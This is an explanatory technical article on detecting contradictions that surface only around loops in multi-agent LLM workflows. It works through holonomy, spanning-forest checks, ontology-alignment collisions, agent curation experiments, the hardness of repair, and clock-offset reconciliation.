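# Detecting contradictions that only appear around cycles in multi-agent AI networks

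## How every pair can agree when the whole cannot

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text, and an LLM agent is an LLM with tools, some memory and a task. Developers increasingly run agents in groups, in which one agent plans, another writes code, and others test it or estimate its cost. Such a group can arrive at claims, translations or decisions that cannot all hold at once, even though every pair of agents that interact agrees. The contradiction appears only when someone follows the links around a closed loop and compares the end with the beginning. Engineers who synchronise clocks or align cameras, and statisticians who combine medical trials, faced this problem before LLM agents existed, and many of the methods for detecting it come from their fields.

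A workflow is the arrangement of steps by which a group of agents does its job. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang) reserves the word for systems whose programmers set the path in advance, and calls a system an agent when the model directs its own steps. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) uses "workflow" for any executable organisation of steps, regardless of how much the system decides during the run. The wider sense is more useful here because a contradiction does not depend on who chose the steps.

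Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected bug reports from 13 software frameworks for building workflows. Despite their different interfaces, these frameworks represent workflows in much the same way, as steps, arrows that carry data or hand over control, and named slots of shared state. A simpler graph is enough for finding contradictions. This *agent graph* has a node for each agent (or its records) and an edge between any two that share, translate or compare something. Two agents that write to the same slot get an edge even if no arrow joins them in the workflow.

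An *edge check* tests only two connected agents and what passes between them, such as whether both mean the same customer or whether a file has the format the receiver expects. A *global assignment* gives each node a state such that together the states satisfy every edge. Even if every edge check passes, a global assignment may not exist.

### Three agents and one impossible requirement

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, reduces the problem to three agents with one yes-or-no variable each. The pairwise checks require A = B, B = C, and A ≠ C. Each requirement can be reasonable on its own. Suppose the variable is whether an agent uses version 2 of a file format. A exchanges files with B, and B exchanges files with C, so each of these pairs needs to use the same version. A and C back each other up in case one version turns out to be broken, so they must use different versions.

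Any two of the requirements A = B, B = C and A ≠ C can hold together. If all three agents use version 2, only A ≠ C fails. If A and B use it and C does not, only B = C fails. If A alone uses it, only A = B fails. But all three requirements cannot hold at once, because A = B and B = C imply A = C. Each of the eight possible assignments breaks either one requirement or all three.

Longer rings behave the same way. *Contextuality* (2020) describes "liar cycles", in which each variable equals the next and the last equals the negation of the first. With a single variable, this is the liar paradox, "This sentence is false." If any one equation is removed, the rest have a solution, so checking larger groups doesn't help if they are still short of the whole ring. In a ring of 50 equations, every group of 49 is consistent. *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* (2015) finds the same pattern in quantum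 measurements, in constraint problems without a solution, and in databases whose tables fit together locally but don't come from any single master table.

### A beam that gains 16 millimetres

Translations can fail in the same way. In Heng's example, three agents record the length of a beam in different units. Design uses metres, Fabrication uses millimetres, and Cost uses inches. Design's 1 m becomes 1000 mm. The conversion from Fabrication to Cost wrongly uses 25 mm per inch instead of 25.4, so 1000 mm becomes 40 inches instead of 39.37. Cost converts back to metres with the correct factor, 0.0254, and gets 1.016 m.

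The natural edge check for a converter is to convert a number and then convert it back. Here 1000 ÷ 25 = 40, and 40 × 25 = 1000, so the faulty converter passes. The other two converters also pass, yet the beam is still 16 mm longer after going around the loop. An edge check that looked up the true length of an inch would find the error, but it would need an outside reference, and nobody has one for much of what agents translate (job titles, product categories, degrees of urgency). Checking the whole loop needs no reference, because a length should come back unchanged whatever the right conversion factors are.

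The *holonomy* of a cycle is the composition of the translations on its edges. In the beam example it is multiplication by 25.4/25, or 1.016. The cycle is consistent when its holonomy is the identity, the translation that changes nothing. The mismatch appears wherever the trip begins, so 1000 mm sent from Fabrication comes back as 1016 mm. It also appears when the trip is reversed. In that direction, 1 m becomes 39.37 inches, then about 984 mm, then 0.984 m, which is a factor of about 1/1.016. *Cycle holonomy captures higher-order compatibility constraints in remote synchronization* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for phase shifts, which add instead of multiplying. Reversing the cycle flips the sign of the mismatch but never removes it.

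The three yes-or-no variables fit the same description. Heng writes "same" as 0 and "opposite" as 1, with 1 + 1 = 0 because two reversals cancel. The labels around the triangle add up to 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, so a value carried once around the triangle comes back reversed.

A holonomy other than the identity proves that at least one translation on the loop is wrong. But a loop check misses errors that cancel, so the holonomy can be the identity even when some translations are wrong. If Cost had also used 25 mm to the inch, the beam's length would have come back as exactly 1 m, and Cost's 40 inches would still have been wrong.

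### The loop theorem

When does one object explain every agent's description of it? To make the question exact, give each agent i a *frame* h(i), an invertible rule that turns the object into agent i's description. Write g(i→j) for the translation from i to j. It fits the frames if it does the same as undoing i's frame and then applying j's:

g(i→j) = h(j) ∘ h(i)⁻¹

The sign ∘ means "after", so compositions run from right to left. The frames are the states that a global assignment must supply. The theorem is that **frames which fit every edge exist exactly when every cycle composes to the identity**. It assumes that each translation is invertible and that g(j→i) undoes g(i→j), which the there-and-back check on an edge tests. It therefore does not cover translations that lose information, such as summaries.

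Requiring frames instead of a single value prevents a faulty loop from passing the check just because the value is zero. A beam of length zero comes back unchanged, since 1.016 times zero is zero, even though the converters are inconsistent.

One half of the proof shows that if the frames exist, the steps around a cycle cancel. On a cycle from agent 1 to agent 2, then 3, and so on back to 1, the first step undoes h(1) and applies h(2), and the second undoes h(2) and applies h(3). Each later step also undoes the frame that the previous step applied, and the last step applies h(1). The full cycle therefore reduces to h(1) ∘ h(1)⁻¹, which is the identity.

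For the other half, suppose every cycle composes to the identity. The frames can then be built one at a time:

1. Pick any agent as the root and give it any frame.
2. Choose a spanning tree, which is a set of edges that reaches every agent and contains no cycle.
3. Move outwards from the root along the tree. Whenever an edge leads from an agent i that has a frame to an agent j that has none, set h(j) = g(i→j) ∘ h(i). A tree has only one path from the root to each agent, so no agent gets two conflicting frames, and every tree edge fits by construction.
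4. Take any edge from i to j outside the tree. Together with the tree path from j back to i it forms a cycle. The frames along the path cancel as before and leave h(i) ∘ h(j)⁻¹, so the holonomy of the cycle is h(i) ∘ h(j)⁻¹ ∘ g(i→j). By assumption this is the identity. Hence g(i→j) = h(j) ∘ h(i)⁻¹, and the edge fits too.

If the graph falls into separate pieces, the same construction works on each piece, and the trees together make a spanning forest.

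The mathematics predates LLM agents. *Cycle and Circle Tests of Balance in Gain Graphs* describes the spanning-tree criterion as "well known and easy to prove". A gain graph has an invertible operation on every edge, and "balanced" means consistent. *The Geometry of Synchronization Problems and Learning Group Actions* (2016) connects holonomy with the existence of frames in more geometric language. Heng credits the earlier work and applies it to agents.

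### The spanning-forest check and the cycle rank

The proof looks at only one cycle for each edge outside the tree, and this makes it a practical test. The *spanning-forest check* propagates frames along a set of edges without cycles and then tests each remaining edge once. The number of remaining edges is the *cycle rank* of the graph:

cycle rank = edges − nodes + connected components

The graph of the three beam agents has cycle rank 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so one test is enough. Adding a fourth agent, Shipping, which works in feet and exchanges lengths with Design and Cost, gives a graph with five edges, four nodes and one component. Its cycle rank is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. As before, only the converter between Fabrication and Cost is wrong. Two different spanning trees give the following results.

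| Edges in the tree | Lengths after propagation | Tests on the remaining edges |
|---|---|---|
| Design–Fabrication, Design–Cost, Design–Shipping | 1 m, 1000 mm, 39.37 in, 3.281 ft | Fabrication–Cost fails (1000 mm gives 40 in); Cost–Shipping passes |
| Design–Fabrication, Fabrication–Cost, Cost–Shipping | 1 m, 1000 mm, 40 in, 3.333 ft | Cost–Design fails (40 in gives 1.016 m); Shipping–Design fails (3.333 ft gives 1.016 m) |

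One test length is enough here because a scaling that leaves 1 m unchanged leaves every length unchanged. For other translations, such as a table that renames categories, the check has to compare the translations in full.

Both trees show that the network is inconsistent. But when the tree includes the faulty converter, both failures are on edges whose converters are correct. A failed test applies to the whole loop that its edge closes, and finding the bad link is a separate, harder problem.

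The four-agent graph contains three loops, but its cycle rank is two, so two tests are enough. Going around both triangles in turn crosses the Design–Cost edge once in each direction. Those crossings cancel, leaving the loop through all four agents, which therefore closes whenever both triangles do. The same method works in bigger graphs. Ten agents that all deal with one another have 45 edges and a cycle rank of 36, so 36 tests cover all 556,014 loops. According to Heng, the whole procedure takes a number of operations proportional to the number of nodes plus edges.

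A *monitor* (software that reads the records of a running workflow and raises an alert or blocks a step) cannot safely test fewer loops than the cycle rank. Heng proves that, for "same or opposite" labels, a monitor that did so would always miss some inconsistent set of labels. Testing only short loops, because they are easy to list, is also unsafe. *Yang-Mills Meets Data* (2025) constructs a grid on a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) where every short loop closes but no global assignment fits the edge data, because the contradiction is on loops that go all the way around.

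### When edge checks are enough

This machinery is unnecessary in one common case, when every agent has committed to a value and every edge check reads those same committed values at its two ends. If all the checks pass, the committed values are themselves a global assignment. In the three-agent example, at least one of the three edge checks fails whatever values A, B and C commit to.

So the failure can occur only if edge checks compare something other than one fixed value per node. Heng points out that agents usually exchange what they consider possible, in the form of constraints, plans or ranges. For example, suppose the record shared by A and B and the record shared by B and C each allow "both 0" and "both 1", while the record shared by A and C allows "0 and 1" and "1 and 0". Any two of these records have one agent in common, and both allow that agent to be 0 or 1, so they match and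 every edge check passes. Reviewing a rule or a converter has the same weakness, because the reviewer approves a relation between two agents without putting a value into it.

Even when values are committed, pairwise checks can all pass on an inconsistent network if they read the values at different times. At noon, A and B both hold 0, so the check that they agree passes. At one o'clock, B and C both hold 0, so their check passes too. A then changes to 1, and at two o'clock the check that A differs from C passes. Each check read the values held at the time, but A no longer agrees with B.

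*QueenBee* (2026), a paper on the design of communication patterns among LLM agents, draws a run as a graph with a separate node for each agent in each round and an edge from each agent's state in one round to its state in the next. A at noon and A at two o'clock are therefore separate nodes. The three checks lie along a chain, which is easy to satisfy, and the broken link is between A's earlier and later states, which nobody checked.

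Bugs like these occur in practice. The recurring kinds that Chen and colleagues list from their bug reports include steps that read a shared slot before the write they depend on, and parallel workers that overwrite each other's results. The standard remedy in databases is to record the version of everything a step reads, then check that those versions are still current before its change takes effect. Heng adds that for an LLM agent, this record has to cover whatever entered the model's context and influenced its proposal, such as a price quote from five turns earlier.

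If pairwise checks allow small differences, every neighbouring pair can pass while the network as a whole disagrees. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Kanna and colleagues (2026) placed 50 agents on a ring and had each estimate a time of day, then repeatedly revise it after seeing its neighbours' estimates. In all 20 trials with gpt-5-mini at low or medium reasoning effort, neighbouring estimates stayed close together, but the estimates around the ring went once through the full 24 hours. If 50 estimates are evenly spread this way, neighbours are only 29 minutes apart, while agents on opposite sides of the ring are twelve hours apart. When the researchers rewired the ring at random, keeping each agent's number of neighbours the same, the panel settled on a common time in all 25 of the main control trials.

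The starting estimates already ran around the clock in order, so the agents in those 20 trials may have preserved the pattern rather than created it. With the starting estimates shuffled, the medium-effort trials on the ring still ended wound, but there were only two of them.

The wound-up panel has a global assignment, because every agent has a committed value and every "close enough" check holds, so strictly speaking it is not a contradiction. But the agents have no common answer. Closeness, unlike equality, does not carry over from neighbour to neighbour, so anyone who needs a common answer has to test for it directly.

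Some contradictions don't involve a cycle. If two agents share a budget of 10 and each sees only its own spending, each can validly spend 6, for a total of 12. That total doesn't appear on any edge, so checking cycles won't reveal the overspending.

### Which workflows contain a cycle

If a graph has cycle rank zero, every edge is already in the spanning forest, so the spanning-forest check has nothing to test. Examples include a chain of planner, coder and tester, and a hub where every worker deals only with a central orchestrator. On such graphs, translations that pass their edge checks always have frames that fit them.

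A workflow can contain a cycle even if work never goes back to an earlier step. Many designers of agent systems describe their workflows as directed acyclic graphs, where "acyclic" means that no path along the arrows returns to its start. *FlowMAS* (2026), for example, builds workflows out of chains, fan-outs and fan-ins, and combines these into trees and diamonds. In a diamond, one agent hands material to two others, and a fourth merges what they produce. No message returns to an earlier agent, but the four edges form a closed path if one ignores the direction of the arrows. That closed path matters for consistency because an invertible translation can also be followed backwards.

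Parab, Singh and Nagar (2026) give a diamond-shaped example in *On Spectra of T-Gain Digraphs*, where two routes, one through x and one through y, meet at node w. Each translation is like turning a dial. Each of the two steps on the route through x turns it 60 degrees forward, and each of the two on the route through y turns it 60 degrees back. Node w therefore receives +120 degrees by one route and −120 by the other, and no single setting agrees with both. A test that checks only directed cycles misses this contradiction because the graph has no directed cycles. Parab and colleagues prove that checking directed cycles is enough when every node can reach every other along the arrows, and they use the diamond to show that this condition cannot be dropped.

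In a workflow, for example, a lawyer agent and an engineer agent might each restate the same brief in their own vocabulary. The agent that merges the results can then receive two incompatible versions, even though each is faithful to the step before it.

A directed loop can also occur when the agent graph has no cycle. The running example in Chen and colleagues is a pipeline of three steps, *research*, *analyze* and *verify*, in which *verify* always hands the work back to *analyze*. The pipeline never stops, and a loop of this kind once ran up a bill of $47,000. In the agent graph, however, the three steps form a chain with two edges. Whether a program halts is a separate question from whether its records are consistent with each other.

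| Workflow | Nodes | Edges | Cycle rank | Does work return to an earlier agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, coder, tester in a chain | 3 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Writer and reviewer exchanging drafts | 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Hub with four workers that report back | 5 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Fork and join with two branches | 4 | 4 | 1 | No |
| Fork and join with five branches | 7 | 10 | 4 | No |

The zero for the hub holds under two conditions. First, the graph must show the edges in the actual run, which may differ from those on the designer's diagram. Yue and colleagues separate a workflow's reusable template from the graph that a particular run uses largely for this reason. If two workers consult the same glossary and rely on each other's entries, they have an edge between them, and the hub has a cycle. Second, the orchestrator must hold one state throughout. If it sends out a brief, revises it while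 the workers are busy and then merges their results against the new version, it becomes two nodes in the drawing that separates rounds, with the workers in between, so the graph is again a fork and a join.

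## Vocabulary mappings that merge distinct things around a loop

Organisations that keep data on the same subject rarely use the same words for it. One conference system files people under *Author* and another under *Paper_Author*, and anyone who combines their records has to decide whether the two names mean the same thing. People and programs decide this for one pair of vocabularies at a time, so a mistake can stay hidden until someone follows the mappings through other vocabularies and back to the first.

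In computing, an *ontology* is a formal vocabulary for a subject. It lists classes (such as Person, Paper and Author), the relations between them, and rules (such as "every Author is a Person"). It is written in a language that software can reason with, which for data on the web is usually OWL, the Web Ontology Language. An *alignment* is a set of links between the names in two ontologies, and a *matcher* is a program that proposes such links.

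The strongest kind of link declares two names equivalent. In OWL, the statement for individual things is owl:sameAs. *The sameAs Problem* (2019) illustrates it with Barack Obama, who has one identifier in DBpedia and another in Wikidata, two large public collections of facts. Once a sameAs statement links the identifiers, software may copy every property recorded under one to the other. A similar link for classes declares that two classes have the same members.

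Halpin, Hayes and Herman (2010), in *When owl:sameAs isn't the Same*, stress that sameAs is symmetric and transitive. If a is the same as b, and b is the same as c, then a is the same as c, even if nobody compared a with c. They also point out that anyone on the web can link to someone else's data this way without permission. Equivalence between classes is also symmetric and transitive, so a new link can have consequences in ontologies its author never opened.

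### How a chain merges a class with its subclass

An ontology of conference organisation called sigkdd has a class *Author* with a subclass *Author_of_paper*. Suppose a matcher compares sigkdd with two other conference vocabularies, K and L, and proposes one link for each pair of ontologies:

- *Author* in sigkdd equals *Author* in K.
- *Author* in K equals *Paper_Author* in L.
- *Paper_Author* in L equals *Author_of_paper* in sigkdd.

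A reviewer could reasonably approve each of these. Every alignment is also one-to-one, so no name has two partners in the other ontology. But by transitivity the three links make *Author* and *Author_of_paper* equivalent. Someone listed in sigkdd as an *Author* for writing a tutorial now counts as the author of a paper, and a search for authors of papers returns every author. Heng of Tote AI found these two classes merged in the output of five real matchers.

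In the agent graph, each ontology is a node and each alignment is an edge. Translating *Author* from sigkdd to K, then to L and back to sigkdd gives *Author_of_paper*, so the holonomy is not the identity. The loop theorem doesn't quite apply because it needs every class to have a translation, and most alignments leave many classes without one. A monitor can instead put names in the same group whenever links connect them, directly or through other names, and flag any group with two names from the same ontology. This takes a single pass over the links. The chain between the two names is the *witness cycle*, the loop that the monitor shows as proof.

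The flag depends on the *unique name assumption*, the rule that two names in one ontology denote two different things. OWL does not include this rule, and without it software would conclude that *Author* and *Author_of_paper* are synonyms. A contradiction in OWL requires more, such as a statement that two classes have no members in common. Heng therefore treats a collision of names as a structural warning, which can be false because some ontologies do contain two names for one thing.

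Some collisions are visible within a single alignment. If *Author* and *Author_of_paper* both had links to the same class in K, anyone reading that alignment could see the problem. A chain of two links that leaves an ontology and returns to it always lies within one alignment, so Heng counts only collisions whose chains have at least three links.

Data integration researchers knew about this kind of failure long before LLM agents. Cudré-Mauroux, Aberer and Feher (2006) composed the mappings between databases around a network and used the results as evidence about which mappings were wrong. In *Not Quite the Same*, de Melo (2013) applied a graph method to a web-scale set of sameAs links and removed hundreds of thousands of violations of identity constraints. *Refining Large Identity Graphs using the Unique Name Assumption* (2023) describes a group of 633 supposedly identical names. The people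 who sorted it by hand labeled some of the names "unknown" because they could not tell what those names referred to. Heng adds a comparison of possible checks, a count of the collisions that no edge check can find, and an experiment with LLM agents.

### Which checks find a planted error

Heng's Study VII compares the checks on artificial networks in which the right answer is known. Each edge has the label "same" or "opposite", as in the three-agent example. The 1,800 test cases use twenty graphs, including rings, grids and complete graphs (where every pair of nodes shares an edge), with cycle ranks from 1 to 25. In 600 cases, Heng flipped the label of one edge on a loop. The other cases were controls, with either no error or an error that simpler checks can find.

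| Check | Flipped labels found | Average number of loops tested when nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single nodes, edges or canonical IDs | 0% | 0 |
| Loops of length up to 3 | 18.3% | 1.1 |
| Loops of length up to 4 | 43.8% | 4.0 |
| Loops of length up to 6 | 66.2% | 14.6 |
| Random loops, as many as the cycle rank | 94.5% | 4.2 |
| Spanning-forest check | 100% | 4.2 |

None of the checks raised a false alarm. The pattern in the table arises because a single flipped label breaks every loop that contains its edge and no others, so a loop check finds the error exactly when it tests a loop through that edge.

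Edge checks miss the error because they don't test loops and the flipped label looks valid by itself. "Opposite" is as legitimate a label as "same", and the flipped label also passes the there-and-back test, as the beam's faulty converter did.

A common engineering shortcut is to give each thing a standard identifier, called a *canonical ID*, and have agents compare identifiers instead of keeping translations between every two agents. Suppose three agents keep records of the same payment, and the translation between any two of them specifies whether they write outgoing money with the same sign or with opposite signs. If all three attach the identifier "payment 17", their identifiers match. But the identifier shows only that they mean the same payment, not how to convert one agent's figure into another's. The translations can contradict each other around the triangle, so that an outgoing payment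 comes back as an incoming one, even though every comparison of identifiers passes.

Canonical IDs can also hide the error in the vocabulary example. If a designer follows the equivalence links and gives the same identifier to all the names they connect, *Author* and *Author_of_paper* will share an identifier, and the collision will then look like agreement. Heng advises keeping the translations as well as the list of equivalences.

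Checking short loops finds the error only when the flipped edge lies on one. The 18.3% is the share of flipped edges that lay on a triangle. In a ring of ten agents, the only loop has length ten, so a check with a limit of six tests nothing. A different selection of graphs would have given different percentages, so we can't expect a limit of six to find two thirds of the errors elsewhere. Raising the limit from three to six multiplied the number of loops to test by thirteen.

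Random loops did much better for the same number of tests as the spanning forest, but a random selection can leave out some edges. On the hardest graph, it found only 76.7% of the errors, and the user gets no indication of what it missed.

The spanning-forest check cannot miss a flipped label on a loop, because its tests all pass only when every loop in the graph closes. (An edge that lies on no loop can have either label without causing a contradiction, which is why Heng flipped only edges on loops.)

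Because Heng planted these errors, the 0% and the 100% confirm the mathematics but don't measure how often such errors occur in practice.

### Collisions in published alignments

To find a natural rate, Heng turned to the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), which runs contests for matchers. In its conference track, OAEI (2025) evaluated seven matchers on seven ontologies about conferences, or 21 pairs. If every pair has an alignment, the resulting graph has cycle rank 21 − 7 + 1 = 15. However, the contest scores alignments link by link against a reference and tests their logic one pair of ontologies at a time.

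Heng's Study VIII treats each matcher's 21 alignments as one network and looks for collisions that can't be found by checking each alignment separately. In 2025, five of the seven matchers' networks contained such collisions, with 50 colliding pairs of names in total. Checking only triangles caught 78% of these pairs.

Triangle checks catch far more here than in Study VII because every two ontologies in this network have an alignment, so every edge lies on several triangles. If the translations covered every class, checking triangles would be enough, since any longer loop in a complete graph breaks up into triangles. Triangle checks miss the remaining 22% because the alignments have gaps. Suppose a chain runs from sigkdd through K, L and M and back to a different class in sigkdd. Splitting this loop into two triangles requires a direct link from the class in L to sigkdd. If the matcher proposed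 no such link, neither triangle contains a complete chain, and only a check of the longer loop finds the collision.

A second study, whose design Heng also fixed before seeing the results, covered every distinct complete network from 2018 to 2024. Of these 45 networks, 23 contained a collision that no edge check can find, including at least one network from each year. Heng gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 65% for the rate. This interval is probably too narrow, because many matchers enter the contest year after year in similar versions, so the 45 networks provide less information than 45 unrelated ones would.

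To check whether the links on these chains were wrong, Heng compared them with ra1, a human-curated reference alignment. In 2025, 41.7% of the links on colliding chains were absent from ra1, compared with 27.0% of the other links. In the earlier networks, chain links were absent more often than other links in 21 cases and less often in two.

A link missing from the reference may be wrong, or the curators may have overlooked it. The 41.7% is therefore an upper bound on the share of wrong links, but only if the links in ra1 are themselves right. There is reason to doubt this, because when OAEI's organisers asked a group of people to vote on the links in ra1, support for some fell from 100% to nearly zero. The voters could not propose new links, so the vote could not correct omissions. OAEI now uses a revised reference, rar2, as its main one.

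The gap between the two percentages is better evidence than either percentage alone. Omissions from the reference raise both figures, so a difference of almost 15 points suggests that colliding chains contain more errors than the rest of the network, unless the curators were especially likely to overlook links on those chains. Heng warns that the significance test for 2025 is optimistic because the chains overlap. Absence from the reference also cannot show that a particular collision is an error. One bad link is enough to make a three-link chain collide, so even if every collision reflected a real error, two thirds of the links on such chains could be correct.

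The count may be more useful as a rough measure of quality. Networks with more collisions tended to agree less with the reference (rank correlation −0.63, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Someone with alignments but no reference could therefore use collision density to decide which matcher's output to examine more closely.

OAEI already applies two logical tests to each merged pair. *Consistency* requires that an alignment does not make it impossible for some class to have members. *Conservativity* requires that it does not introduce new relations between the classes of either original ontology. *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024) gives a practical test for conservativity. The test compares the subclass relations that follow from one ontology alone with those that follow between the same classes once the other ontology and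 the alignment are added. The alignment passes if there are no new relations for either ontology. This test is weaker than full conservativity, which no algorithm can decide for every ontology in OWL's main logical version.

Merging *Author* with *Author_of_paper* violates conservativity because it implies that every Author is an Author_of_paper, which sigkdd alone does not imply. This new relation follows only from all three alignments together, so a conservativity test that checks one pair of ontologies at a time can pass every pair and still miss it.

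All seven matchers in 2025 also violated conservativity within single pairs of ontologies, from two violations for LogMap to slightly over 100 each for Agent-OM and ALIN. OAEI cautions that some of these may be "false positives", because a new relation can be true even if neither ontology implied it. Heng's collisions may include false positives for the same reason.

### Agents that each curate one pair

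In Study IX, Heng had LLM agents choose which candidate links to keep in 40 tasks from real OAEI alignments and 20 control tasks. Each of the 40 tasks had a conflict among its candidate links that no edge check can find, while the control tasks had no such conflict.

In one experiment, a single agent saw all the candidates of a task at once, with instructions that explained transitivity and the unique name rule. It left no conflicts in any of the 40 tasks. Its alignments were better than those of a conventional program that cuts the weakest link of a chain on 26 tasks, and worse on 10. When everything fits into one context, a strong model given the rules can therefore do the global check itself, making a separate monitor unnecessary. Context limits, privacy and access rights can rule this out, and using a single agent also gives up the division of labour that many developers want from several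 agents.

In the other experiment, a separate agent call curated each pair of ontologies and saw only that pair. Heng then merged the results. The table also gives the F1 score, which combines the share of kept links that are correct with the share of correct links that the agents kept. A perfect score is 1.

| Arrangement | Tasks with a hidden conflict left | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with the full view | 0 of 40 | 0.803 |
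| Split views, no check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Split views, check of each pair | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Split views, check of the whole network | 0 of 40 | 0.774 |

All 40 sets of candidates contained a conflict. In 31 of them, the agents with split views rejected at least one link on each offending chain because it looked wrong in its own pair. In the other nine, every link on some chain looked right to the agent that reviewed it, so the conflict remained. The pairwise check never raised an alert, because no single pair contained a conflict. The network check flagged exactly those nine tasks and none of the controls.

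The repair was much less successful than the detection. When the network check found a bad chain, Heng's software sent it to every agent that had approved a link on it. Each agent saw that its link was part of a contradiction and dropped it. The agents removed 47 links to settle nine conflicts, although one well-chosen removal per conflict would have been enough. Mean F1 over the 40 tasks fell from 0.796 to 0.774. If the 31 tasks without an alert kept their scores, the nine repaired tasks lost an average of about 0.1.

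All the tasks started from a known conflict, so 9 out of 40 does not estimate how often agents with split views cause collisions in ordinary work. The experiment also used only one model, gpt-6-sol. Heng reports that the model's choices were less stable when the same candidates were renumbered or reformatted than when the model was run again without changes.

Heng repeated Study VIII on older data, but no other group appears to have replicated any of the three studies. Heng has promised to release the code and the run records. Study VIII is the easiest to repeat independently because OAEI publishes the matchers' alignments.

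### Why repair is harder than detection

The spanning-forest check visits each edge once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. But Heng shows that finding the smallest set of changes that removes every contradiction is NP-hard. A method that solved every case of it quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

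The argument uses one of those problems, *Max-Cut*. The task in Max-Cut is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Take any graph and label all its edges "opposite". A global assignment gives each node a 0 or a 1, and so divides the nodes into two groups. An edge between the groups fits its label. An edge inside a group doesn't, and someone would have to change its label to "same". For a given division, the number of changes is therefore the number of edges inside the groups, and the best division is the one with the most edges between them:

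smallest number of changes = number of edges − largest cut

If all three edges of a triangle are labelled "opposite", at most two can run between the groups, so one label has to change. Five agents that all deal with one another have ten edges. The best division puts two agents in one group and three in the other, with six edges between them, so four labels have to change. These cases are easy because the graphs are so regular. But a fast method for finding the smallest repair in every graph could also find the largest cut in any graph, by starting with every edge labelled "opposite". Since Max-Cut is NP-hard, finding the smallest repair is NP-hard too. Some families of graphs are easier, including those that can be drawn on paper without crossing edges.

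Equivalence links lead to a similar problem. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) credits earlier research on alignments with showing that repair is a *minimal hitting set* problem. Each conflict comes from a set of links, and the repair has to remove at least one link from every such set. If two conflicts share a link, removing it resolves both. Finding the smallest set of links to remove is NP-hard in general.

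Hardness of this kind does not explain the losses in Study IX, where conflicts were few and a single removal would have settled each one. The agents removed too much because they all received the same complaint and none had the job of deciding who should act on it. Heng suggests testing other arrangements, such as a single arbiter or a rule that cuts the weakest link.

The smallest repair is also not always the right one. In the *Author* example, removing any one of the three links ends the collision, so all three repairs are equally small. Identifying the faulty link requires other evidence, such as the matcher's confidence in each link.

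Practical repair tools approximate the best repair. *Ontology alignment repair through modularization and confidence-based heuristics* (2013) describes a program that extracts the parts of the ontologies involved in conflicts, then uses rules of thumb to choose which links to remove. In tests it did better than the leading repair systems of the time, judged by the number of unsatisfiable classes left and the number of links removed. But repairing only after matching has finished lowers *recall*, the share of correct links that survive, and agents that drop links after a merge run the same risk. To reduce this loss, the program's developers planned to let the matcher call it during matching. LogMap already works this way, and it can either lower its confidence in a suspect link or discard the link.

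The method in *Consistency Is Not Coherence* repairs a link by adjusting its direction instead of deleting it. It extends a one-way link towards full equivalence where it can, and attaches a counterexample wherever it does not. In the *Author* example, the faulty link equates *Author* in K with *Paper_Author* in L. A one-way link would mean only that every Paper_Author is an Author. Together, the three links around the loop would then imply that every Author_of_paper in sigkdd is an Author, which sigkdd already contained.

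## Clock offsets and deadlines that do not add up

Unlike class names, which either match or don't, two measurements of the same quantity almost never match exactly. A loop check on measurements, such as computer clock readings, therefore has to allow for ordinary error.

Every computer keeps time with a crystal, and no two crystals run at exactly the same speed. *Exploiting a Natural Network Effect for Scalable, Fine-grained Clock Synchronization* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports that in data-centre tests, two servers' clocks typically drifted apart by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) every second, and sometimes by 30.

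One computer can't read another's clock directly. It can only exchange messages with it, and these take an unknown time to arrive. Computers therefore estimate their *offset*, the amount by which one clock is ahead of the other, in pairs. Say A sends a message at time t1 on its own clock, and B receives it at t2 on B's clock. B replies at t3 on its clock, and A receives the reply at t4. The Precision Time Protocol, a common standard, then computes

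offset of B from A = ((t2 − t1) − (t4 − t3)) / 2

Suppose the time stamps put the outward trip at 50 microseconds and the return trip at 10. If both directions actually take equally long, B's clock is 20 microseconds ahead and each trip took 30. Finkenzeller, Butowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *PTPsec* that if the outward trip takes longer than the return, the estimated offset is wrong by half the difference.

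### A surplus of three microseconds

True offsets add up to zero around any loop. If a, b and c are the readings of three clocks at one instant, then (b − a) + (c − b) + (a − c) = 0, because each reading appears once with a plus and once with a minus. *Cooperative Synchronization in Wireless Networks* (2013) uses this rule for offsets and for the logarithms of the ratios between clock speeds. The holonomy of a loop of clocks is therefore the sum of these values around the loop, and the loop is consistent when the sum is zero.

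Suppose we measure clock B as 20 microseconds ahead of clock A, C as 15 ahead of B, and C as 32 ahead of A. The first two measurements put C 35 ahead of A, so the offsets around the loop sum to 20 + 15 − 32 = 3 instead of zero, and no three clock readings fit all three measurements.

*Least squares* chooses the clock values that minimize the sum of the squared misfits. Putting the whole surplus on one edge gives a sum of 3² = 9, while putting one microsecond on each edge gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the minimum. The fitted offsets are 19, 14 and 33, which add up (19 + 14 = 33). Equal shares are right if the three measurements are equally reliable. Otherwise, weighted least squares gives the edges with noisier measurements a larger share.

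For a connected network of any shape, *Fundamentals of Large Sensor Networks* (2009) gives the solution as

v = (M Mᵀ)⁻¹ M o

Here o lists the measured offsets and v lists the fitted clock values relative to a reference clock. The matrix M has a row for each clock except the reference and a column for each edge. An entry is +1 if the edge ends at that clock, −1 if it starts there, and 0 otherwise. Mᵀ is M with rows and columns exchanged. With A as the reference, the formula amounts to two equations for the values b and c:

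- 2b − c = 20 − 15 = 5
- −b + 2c = 15 + 32 = 47

The solution is b = 19 and c = 33. The clocks can also reach it without a central computer if each one repeatedly moves to the average of the values its neighbours imply. At the solution, the values implied for B are 0 + 20 = 20 from A and 33 − 15 = 18 from C, which average to B's value of 19.

The *residual* is what remains of the measurements after subtracting the fitted offsets:

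r = o − Mᵀv

In the example the residuals are +1, +1 and −1. Going around the loop reverses the sign of the last one, so they add up to the surplus of 3. The residual is zero exactly when every loop closes. (Statisticians who compare medical treatments split it further, to learn which loops it comes from.)

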